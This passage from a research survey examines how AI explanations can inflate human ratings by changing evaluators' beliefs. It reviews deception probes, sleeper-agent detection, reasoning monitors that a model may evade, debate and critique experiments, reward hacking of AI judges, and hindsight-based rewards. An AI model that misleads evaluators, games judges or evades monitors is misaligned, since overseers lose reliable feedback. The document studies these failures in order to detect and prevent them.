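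### From political opinions to technical beliefs

Velez and colleagues' result is good evidence that a passing remark in an unrelated conversation changes little, even from a familiar assistant. It also suggests that persuasion can lower approval. Participants who received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. When a reward model scored replies to the same messages, the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion, the kind that worked best in this experiment.

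Explanations of technical work could be more effective than the chatbot's arguments. They come with the output, so no one has to find an opening for them. The evaluator usually wants an explanation and has less reason to see it as persuasion. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas the experts in Bauer and colleagues' study were influenced more by explanations that agreed with them. The political study that found AI could only weaken attitudes suggests the opposite, perhaps because people who already feel strongly have little room to feel more so. We can't tell from either result how firmly a programmer would hold a new belief about fast pages.

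Political opinions are also partly about values, and no event will prove someone wrong to favour a basic income, but experience can show that a belief about a web page is false. A user who runs the site may notice within days that visitors are seeing old data, and will then trust fast pages less. A paid rater will probably never see the page again. So although a model can target users more easily, a false causal belief may last longer in paid raters.

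## How to detect ratings gained by changing beliefs

Developers who want to know whether explanations are raising ratings by changing raters' beliefs have to test for it, because they can't rely on raters to discover their own mistakes.

### Rating the same outputs with and without explanations

The simplest test starts with outputs that developers already know to be right or wrong. One group of evaluators sees them with explanations, another sees them without, and both accept or reject each one. Suppose there are 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, with these results:

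| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Overall approval | 50% | 65% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 40 points | 30 points |
| Verdicts that are correct | 70% | 65% |

Approval rises by 15 points, so a policy trained on these verdicts would get more reward for explaining its outputs. It would also get less extra reward for being right, because the gap in approval between right and wrong outputs has shrunk.

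The approval rate alone could not have shown this, because it would also have been 65% if evaluators had accepted 95 right outputs and 35 wrong ones. In that case, the explanations would have raised the share of correct verdicts to 80%. Fan and colleagues' trust miscalibration gap can't distinguish these cases either, because it doesn't include a comparison with a condition without explanations.

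A sample of this size is large enough to show the rise in approval clearly, but not the fall in the gap. Even if every verdict is independent, the 10-point change has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance could easily produce it. Developers would need roughly 650 right and 650 wrong outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

The evaluators who see explanations and those who don't have to be different people, so that what someone learns from an explanation doesn't affect their ratings of answers shown without one. A third group could see text of the same length that describes the output without defending it. If approval rises just as much in that group, evaluators are probably rewarding thoroughness. To isolate the effect of training, developers could attach explanations written before and after training to the same answers.

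None of these comparisons reveals what evaluators came to believe.

### Asking evaluators what they believe

Researchers can ask evaluators about their beliefs directly, using questions that separate prediction from causation, as Tešić and Hahn did. In the web page example, they might ask how likely it is that a page that loads immediately has been repaired, and whether such a page would show a change someone had just made in the database.

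Evaluators would report their beliefs before and after a rating session. A comparison group would rate the same outputs without explanations, because people also learn from the outputs themselves. Suppose the average belief that a fast page has been repaired rises from 50% to 90% in the group with explanations and from 50% to 60% in the comparison group. The explanations then account for 30 points of the 40-point rise.

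Both groups would next judge new pages from a different source, with no AI text attached. If the people who had read explanations accept more masked pages than the other group, they are applying what they learned to work that the AI had no part in. Repeating this a few weeks later would show whether the belief lasts. Bauer and colleagues' test with the flat in Chemnitz followed much of this design.

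The questions and the new cases are both necessary. A belief can change without clearly affecting what people do, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, so new cases are needed to check whether verdicts got worse. If they did, the questions help identify which belief caused the change.

Researchers also have to guess which beliefs to ask about, and training may favour explanations that teach a belief nobody thought to ask about. Evaluators' written reasons, such as those Wen and colleagues collected, could suggest which beliefs to include. Asking can also change the result, because someone who has just answered a question about hidden faults may start looking for them. Researchers can estimate this effect by having some evaluators skip the first questionnaire.

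### Predicting the model from its explanation

Beliefs about the AI are easier to check than beliefs about the world, because anyone with access to the model can run it again. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test of whether an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to related questions, called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and the test checks whether it does.

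For each explanation, a language model writes several related questions. People then say what answer the explanation implies for each one, or that it implies none. Finally, the researchers put the questions to the model being tested and calculate

precision = correct predictions / questions for which people could make a prediction.

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions. It is high when an explanation lets people predict answers to a wide variety of questions.

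In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. Precision, the share of such expectations that match the model's actual answers, averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, so the test can detect explanations that misrepresent a model.

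How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of 0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39. We therefore can't expect training on approval to make explanations more accurate about the model.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers anyway. Later studies therefore collect predictions first without the explanation and then with it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the two accuracies into a single figure:

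gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

This is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanation provides. It ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking action. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

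Those predictors were language models. For the people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, whose accuracy barely rose, the same formula gives a gain of only about 5%. The questions and the models being explained were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that developers should be careful about using model predictors to estimate what human evaluators will learn.

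In the web page example, this test could show that the claim "I traced the delay to its source and removed it" is false. An evaluator who believes the claim will predict that the assistant also traces faults on sites where it can't save a copy. Running the assistant on such a site would show whether it does.

An explanation can easily pass the test while giving the reader a false belief about the world. If the model in the bird example did say that penguins can fly, its explanation would be perfectly precise, but the reader would have learned something false about birds. Likewise, if an assistant always treats fast pages as repaired, readers can predict its behavior from its false explanation that fast pages have no faults left.

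### Looking inside the model

Developers can also look for signs of deception in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can do this with a probe, a small classifier that turns these numbers into a score. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, 50% is no better than guessing, and anything below 50% means the probe tends to score good outputs higher than bad ones.

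Wen and colleagues tried a method that earlier researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Those researchers compared the model's activations when it said it was a helpful AI with its activations when it said it was not. They used the difference as a direction and scored each output by how far its activations lay along it. The method detected the planted flaws with an AUROC of 99.3%.

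Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. Even that result was little better than chance on the policy they had trained with RLHF.

One likely reason is that a trigger switches a sleeper agent between two ways of working, so a probe only has to detect the switch. RLHF doesn't train a trigger into the policy, which may produce right and wrong outputs in much the same way, with nothing in its activations to distinguish them.

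The faults described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* make this explanation more plausible for the question-answering task. Because most of each story was missing, the policy had little chance to learn which answers were right, and a probe can't find information that a policy doesn't contain. The programming policy had more information, but it may still not have represented which of its programs were wrong. The re-examination did not repeat the probing experiment.

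The result is therefore weak evidence about policies that have the correct information and mislead people anyway. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant would be a better test, because it sometimes claimed that a product had a feature that its data listed as missing.

The problem may also have been the probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on contexts without deception scored close to zero at a model's final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 100%. The final layer contained the information, but the first set of probes gave reversed predictions.

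### Newer probes and written reasoning

In more recent results, a probe's performance depends heavily on what researchers train it to find. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. Its AUROC averaged 69% but was only 37% on a collection in which a model lied under pressure about facts it knew. Probes trained on examples from the same collection as the test scored above 99% in nine of the ten. Developers can therefore detect a particular kind of deception well if they have labelled examples of it, but they may have none for a misleading style of explanation that training has only just produced.

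In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's written reasoning stated what its answers denied. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning had typical scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lies.

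Much larger training sets seem to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and reported good results in the setting that Cooney and colleagues had found difficult. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The liar could not be identified from the text, but a probe told the denials apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

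Even those error rates would produce many false alarms if lies were rare. If one response in 100 were a lie, 10,000 responses would include 100 lies. The probe would catch 94 of them but also flag 297 honest responses, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for statements that the model believes to be false, and explicitly exclude misleading statements that are true. Such a probe would probably not flag the true fact about job tenure that Burkovskaya and Starkov's business school uses to mislead a careful employee. It would probably also not flag a false causal lesson that the model treats as true.

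A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could catch a plan to mislead even if every statement in the final answer were true. But the reasoning may contain no such plan. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that wrote summaries of loan applications for a second copy of itself to judge. Training rewarded decisions that favoured some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have worked out how to evade the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries alone aren't enough to tell which.

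Written reasoning may also become less informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their monitors to work without it, partly because developers have repeatedly put training pressure on it by accident. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead trains models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. This would help only if the training rewards reasoning for being informative, not just for satisfying the monitor.

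### Telling teaching from manipulation

Smith and colleagues exclude flattery and similar behaviours from their definition of deception because developers can measure these behaviours directly and train them away. This is harder to do with changes in evaluators' beliefs, because good teaching also changes beliefs.

Suppose two assistants each tell a different evaluator that a page that loads instantly has almost certainly been repaired. Both evaluators raise their estimate of the chance that a fast page has been repaired from 50% to 90%, give fast pages higher ratings and say that the explanation helped. Among the pages they rate afterwards, 90% of the first assistant's fast pages have been repaired, compared with 20% of the second's. The explanation therefore corrected the first evaluator's estimate, which had been 40 points too low, but made the second's 70 points too high instead of 30.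 Because the explanations, ratings and changes in belief are identical in both cases, only inspecting the database queries would distinguish teaching from manipulation.

Evaluators can't make this distinction by thinking harder about what they learned, because they would be relying on the same beliefs they are trying to check. They need an independent standard of truth, and whoever applies it should not have read the explanation or be relying on the same sign of success. For programs, the standard could be a large set of tests that neither the policy nor the evaluator has seen. For questions about a text, it could be the judgment of several readers with no time limit. Testing a causal belief requires an intervention, such as changing a record in the database and reloading the page. Using a second AI model as the standard is riskier, since Liu and colleagues found that invented justifications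 could get high scores from more than one model.

Developers could easily create known errors to test evaluators against by planting them in good outputs, then count how many of the errors evaluators miss. But planted errors may differ from those that training produces, just as the sleeper agent's planted flaws were a poor guide to the errors of Wen and colleagues' policy.

Whatever standard developers use, they need to apply it to evaluators' verdicts as well as to the statements in the explanation, because true statements can mislead. They also need to keep applying it to new outputs, because the lesson about fast pages might be accurate when an evaluator learns it but become false if training leads the policy to mask more often.

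This kind of checking is expensive, but developers can check a random sample and use it to estimate how much explanations inflate ratings overall. Detection is hardest for tasks where nobody can establish the truth even for a sample, and developers often rely on human ratings for those tasks. Experiments can still show that explanations change beliefs and raise ratings on such tasks, but not whether the evaluators are learning or being misled.

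## Having a second AI dispute the explanation

The web-page assistant could mislead its evaluator partly because nobody else in the exchange had a reason to mention the slow query. A second AI rewarded for proving the first one wrong would have a reason. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, an evaluator who can't check an answer could still judge an argument about it.

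### Debate, critique and the single adviser

In a debate, two AIs, usually copies of the same model, argue for different answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran theirs as follows:

1. Each debater receives the question and an answer to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In two further rounds, both read everything so far and write again, which lets them attack each other's claims.
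4. A judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In critique, only one AI gives an answer, and another lists the answer's flaws before the evaluator rates it. For example, a critic of the web-page repair might write that the query still takes eight seconds. Some versions let the first AI reply to the criticism.

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the AI the wrong answer about half the time and don't tell the judge when. This puts the judge in much the same position as an RLHF evaluator reading a model's explanation of its own answer.

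### Three experiments with human judges

Khan and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read but the judges could not. The AIs could quote from the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. The judges had practiced for weeks, so they were better prepared than many raters.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already held strong views. They recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Half of them accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half doubted it.

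The newest and largest of the three studies is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026). It had 507 participants and covered ten scientific topics that most of them would know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and the debates contained no verified quotations.

| Share of judges choosing the right answer | Single adviser, before → after | Debate, before → after |
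|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

(Khan and colleagues' 60% comes from a separate test in which judges saw only the question and the two answers.)

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser barely changed average accuracy because it helped judges when it was right and misled them about as much when it was wrong. Their breakdown of the sessions implies that about 84% of judges finished with the right answer when the adviser was right, and only 37% when it was wrong. Judges had started at about 61% in both cases. About half of those who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

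Judges' average accuracy with the single adviser therefore depends on how often the adviser was wrong, which was set at half the time. If judges kept responding at these rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than debate did. For training, though, the gap in approval between right and wrong answers matters more. With a single adviser, judges accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. In debates, they chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 40 points. A policy trained on the debate verdicts would therefore gain about twice as much from being right.

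Judges who accepted the scientific consensus finished 15 points higher with debate than with the adviser, but the difference for sceptics was under five points and may be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges in the debate group happened to start well below 50%, and with roughly 90 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another set of judges went from 52% to 63% after reading debates. That rise could also be chance, but the two results together make a real benefit more likely. The second set of judges then discussed the debates in groups, which added nothing. Combining their separate verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote worked better, with 65% of the votes going to the right answer.

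Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes judges' broader beliefs about a topic. Some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the plausible range is 49% to 67%, so it may not.

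### Where an opponent adds little

Debate did best in the experiment where the debaters had read something that the judges had not. Its advantage is less reliable when everyone has the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on tasks with checkable answers. According to Carro and colleagues, it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two copies of a model that can't tell a repaired page from a masked one would therefore have little to reveal to an evaluator by debating.

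Giving people reasons for two answers is not enough by itself to help them catch a model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the gain was 17 points where the model's own answer was right and only about five where it was wrong, and the five-point gain could be due to chance. People mostly adopted correct suggestions rather than catching mistakes. This may be partly because the two explanations did not respond to each other.

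The evidence on critique is also mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's bug-finding model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critique can also steer its reader, since it is a kind of explanation. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four readers towards one view of the paper, but so small a group is weak evidence.

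Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read Carro and colleagues' debates, while the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the AI judges answered most questions correctly without a debate, so the debates had more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

### Competing stories can cancel the evidence

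Schwartzstein and Sunderam give a theoretical reason to doubt that competition between persuaders leads listeners to the truth. In their model, the listener adopts whichever story fits the data best. Suppose two persuaders want to push the listener's belief in opposite directions, and the listener will consider any story. A story that moves the belief cannot fit the data perfectly, so the opposing persuader can win with one that fits better and moves the belief less. This continues until one of them offers a story in which the data were inevitable whatever the truth is. That story fits perfectly but gives the listener no reason to update, so the belief stays at the prior.

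In the web page example, the fast load raised the evaluator's belief that the page was fixed from 20% to 36% under the default story, and an unopposed assistant could raise it to 80%. A rival can reply that pages load immediately whether or not anyone has fixed them. This story has a fit of 1, compared with 0.25 for the assistant's, and it returns the belief to 20%. If the default story was accurate, the evaluator now underestimates the chance of a fix by 16 points instead of overestimating it by 44. The belief is more accurate than with the assistant alone, but less accurate than with no persuasion. The rival would give the same reply to an honest assistant that had really fixed the page.

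A rival who must give the true reasons is at a further disadvantage. In the example of the entrepreneur with two failures and three successes, suppose the investor will now consider any story. An optimistic persuader can raise the forecast for the next company to 99% if the rival tells the true story, but only to 76% if the rival may tell any story that leads to the accurate forecast. In the second case, the rival's story is false, but it fits the record 29 times better than the true story does.

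The same trick works for the web page. A debater could bring the evaluator to the accurate belief of 36% by claiming that pages load at once after every cure and 44% of the time without one. In the default story, which we assume is accurate, these figures are 45% and 20%. The false version has a fit of 0.56, more than twice that of the true one. But an evaluator who accepts it will also conclude that a page that is still slow cannot have been cured, when the real chance that it was cured is about 15%.

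Debaters who are rewarded for winning have an incentive to tell stories like this. A debate could therefore improve an evaluator's verdict while teaching them a false rule about how pages work. The experiments mostly measured verdicts, which would not reveal whether evaluators had learned a false rule. Only Carro and colleagues' questions about a different part of the topic come close to testing for that.

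The honest side may find false causal claims especially hard to rebut. Burkovskaya and Starkov argue that mentioning one or two well-chosen variables can make someone believe in a false causal link, while correcting that belief can require naming every common cause. That is a lot to fit into 150 words, the limit for each turn in Khan and colleagues' debates.

### Evidence that neither side can reinterpret

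Khan and colleagues' judges changed their beliefs, probably because of the quotations. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competing explanations cancel out only the effect of evidence that is open to interpretation. A sentence quoted word for word from the story that plainly contradicts one of the answers is hard to interpret any other way.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 74% of the cases where judges chose the wrong answer after talking to a single adviser, they had failed to get the adviser to reveal the evidence against that answer. This was the most common cause of their mistakes. An opponent who has read the same story can supply that evidence without being asked.

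Khan and colleagues also varied the debate format, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotes and least accurate when it saw only their arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side. They limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Jain and colleagues found something similar with people checking facts, who relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict, but not when they saw only the search results and passages it had found.

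But a genuine quotation can still mislead. Wen and colleagues' trained policy, for example, quoted real fragments out of context. The judge may even give such a quotation too much weight if the debaters' competing arguments have cancelled out everything else the judge could have considered. The other debater then has to find a better quotation, and often doesn't. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation at all.

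For a web page, a test would be more useful than a quotation. A critic can ask the evaluator to change a database record and reload the page. If the page still shows the old record, the assistant can't easily explain that away, and the critic doesn't have to list the other reasons a page might load quickly. This only works where someone can run the test, and many tasks that depend on human ratings have no equivalent.

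### Training models to win

The three experiments with human judges used models that had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues approximated such training by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. AI judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as single advisers did. This is encouraging for debate, although the debaters could still quote from the story.

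In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model does the judging. The judge was a weaker model that was not updated during training, and it voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that judged the solution correct, and the critic's was the share that judged it incorrect.

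Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a policy rewarded for answers that were actually correct. The difference at the peak is small, but the critic also kept accuracy from falling afterwards, which matters when developers have no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

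The benefit depended on keeping the critic's comments short. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated flaws.

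No people took part in that experiment, so it can't show what human judges would reward. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give reason to worry about what they would reward in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI systems and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, try to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. Although the debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

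The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held one system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but evaluators give their ratings within minutes.

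Each listener heard only one side, so the study doesn't show that a skilled liar would beat an honest opponent in a debate. It does suggest that judges will miss many false claims unless the opponent points them out. Word limits can stop one side from winning by saying more, and using copies of the same model for both sides keeps them roughly equal in skill. If developers instead used an older, more trusted model to criticise a stronger one, the sides would be unequal, and the judge might prefer the stronger model's more skilful answer even when the critic was right.

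## Changing what the reward measures

A critic gives the evaluator more to read, but the reward is still the evaluator's opinion after reading. Other proposals change the reward itself. The web-page assistant can mislead by making a false claim about one page, such as "I traced the delay to its source and removed it," or by teaching a false lesson about all pages, such as "A page that loads at once has no fault left." A proposal that stops training from rewarding the false claim may still let it reward the false lesson.

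| Proposal | Would it catch the false claim? | Would it catch the false lesson? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the reward model what caused the result | Yes, if developers think to test for a saved copy | No |
| Collect ratings after the consequences | Yes, if the consequences expose the slow query | Only as counterexamples build up |
| Model evaluators' beliefs and correct for them | In principle | In principle |
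| Reward explanations that improve people's predictions | Only if the questions cover that page | Yes, if the test cases include masked pages |
| Collect feedback on actions the policy didn't take | No | Only part of its effect on later ratings |

### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

A policy's text alone doesn't show a reward model how the policy reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up two tasks where this matters. In one, Llama-3.1-8B solved algebra problems with a "math book" in its prompt. The book contained the solution, but the instructions told the model not to use it. In the other, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a named profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

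The researchers first had the model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Compared with taking a single response, this raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that disclosed using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%.

The jump in accuracy probably doesn't reflect more cheating, because accuracy also rose when the book didn't contain the solution, and the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun task is better evidence that selection can reward a forbidden shortcut. There, naming the profession added 7.6 points to the rate of stereotyped answers before selection and 20.9 points after it, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

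Ferreira and colleagues' remedy is to test what caused the answer and give the reward model the result:

1. The model answers with the forbidden information in its prompt.
2. The researchers replace that information with something harmless, such as the solution to an unrelated problem, and the model answers again.
3. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response admitting that it used the shortcut.
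4. The reward model scores the response with that sentence attached.

A policy can't avoid the added sentence through careful wording, because the test depends only on its answers. A response gets the same sentence whether it hides or discloses the shortcut, so the policy gains little by hiding it.

The test can go wrong because a model that picks its words partly at random may change its answer by chance. A stricter version therefore adds the sentence only if the first answer was correct (or stereotyped) and the second wasn't. When the researchers again chose the best of 16 responses, the stricter version removed 41% of the advantage from the math book, compared with 9% for the simpler version, and 71% of the effect of naming the profession, compared with 32%.

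The model was also trained on preferences from the reward model. The table shows how often the model's explanations were unfaithful, meaning that the shortcut changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention the shortcut.

| Reward used in training | Math book | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| With the simpler test | 28.3% | 10.7% |
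| With the stricter test | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Training with either test clearly helped on pronouns. The differences for the math book are small. With a majority vote over 16 responses, the model gave more unfaithful explanations after training with even the stricter test (32.5%) than it had before training (27.2%).

For the slow web page, developers could run the assistant again on a server that can't store copies. If the page is then slow, the saved copy had made it fast, and a note saying so would contradict the assistant's claim to have removed the delay at its source. But the note only helps a judge who knows that a saved copy isn't a repair. Ferreira and colleagues' reward model already gave lower scores to correct answers that admitted using the book. A reward model fitted to raters who think every fast page is repaired could receive the note without lowering the answer's score.

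Developers also have to know which shortcut to test for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate much of this search. An AI investigator reads a model's responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

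Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. Running one for each of the roughly 31,000 prompts in the last step of InstructGPT's training would cost $31,000 to $62,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The bigger problem is that the search starts from behaviour that looks odd, and a fast page doesn't look odd when the user asked for one.

Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's activations, which might have revealed causes with less work than running the model again. None of the tools helped it predict which edits would change the model's behaviour.

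### Rating after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the checkout is rating what they expect to receive, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) proposes collecting the rating once the customer knows what they bought. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model acting as a "world model" simulates the outcome of the user's decision, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

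In simplified form, the two ratings are

rating at the checkout = Σ b(s | response) × U(s)

rating in hindsight = Σ W(s) × U(s).

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having the feature the customer wants. U(s) is the value of the customer's decision in that state, b is what the evaluator believes after reading the response, and W is the world model's probability for each state. W is estimated without using the response, so the assistant can't change it by describing the television differently.

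The main experiments use a shopping task much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. A purchase is worth −1 if the product lacks the feature and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product has it. Buying nothing is worth 0. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings gave satisfaction of 0.41 and an average true value of 0.18.

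A study with 200 people then compared two versions of a similar model, Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that surveyed customers only at the checkout would have found no meaningful difference between the two assistants.

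However, people judged only the finished assistants, while a language model played the customer and gave the feedback during training. Outcomes in the shopping task are also unusually easy to simulate because a table lists every product's features. The method did work with a weaker simulator. When the small assistant model served as its own world model, the true value after training was 0.12, compared with −0.71 from immediate ratings.

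How far ahead the evaluator can see matters too. The paper proves that N steps of hindsight leave an error of at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

in the difference between two outcomes that the evaluator compares. Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 50. A fault that appears after the last step has no effect on the rating.

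In the web-page example, reloading the page a minute later only makes it load fast again. The evaluator needs to see what happens after someone edits a record. Suppose hindsight reveals the truth about a fast page with probability h and otherwise leaves the evaluator's belief q unchanged. Then

masking scores 2 + 8q(1 − h), and

attempting the repair scores 0.6 × [2 + 8q + 8h(1 − q)].

At q = 0.5, attempting the repair scores higher once h exceeds 37.5%. If the false lesson has raised q to 0.9, h must exceed about 48%. So even when the evaluator believes the lesson, hindsight can make attempting the repair score higher, provided it exposes masking about half the time.

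It is less certain that the evaluator also stops believing the lesson. Each exposed page is a counterexample, but the evaluator can treat the first few as exceptions. If the outcomes are simulated, the counterexamples appear only if the world model includes the possibility that fast pages have hidden faults. As *RLHS* argues, the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since its responses can't affect them, but it can still benefit from errors that are already there. If fast pages stay up to date in the simulation, masking scores well in hindsight too.

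The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. People often discover software faults through such chains. For instance, a customer sees an old price and complains, and a different team traces the complaint to the saved copy.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Developers could also leave the ratings alone and change how they interpret them. If they know an evaluator thought a page was repaired, they can treat the high rating as evidence that the evaluator values repair, rather than whatever the assistant actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré (2025), develops the theory behind this kind of correction.

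Their human belief model has four parts:

- a list of **features**, the things the evaluator cares about
- an **ontology**, which gives the extent to which each feature is really present in each run of the AI
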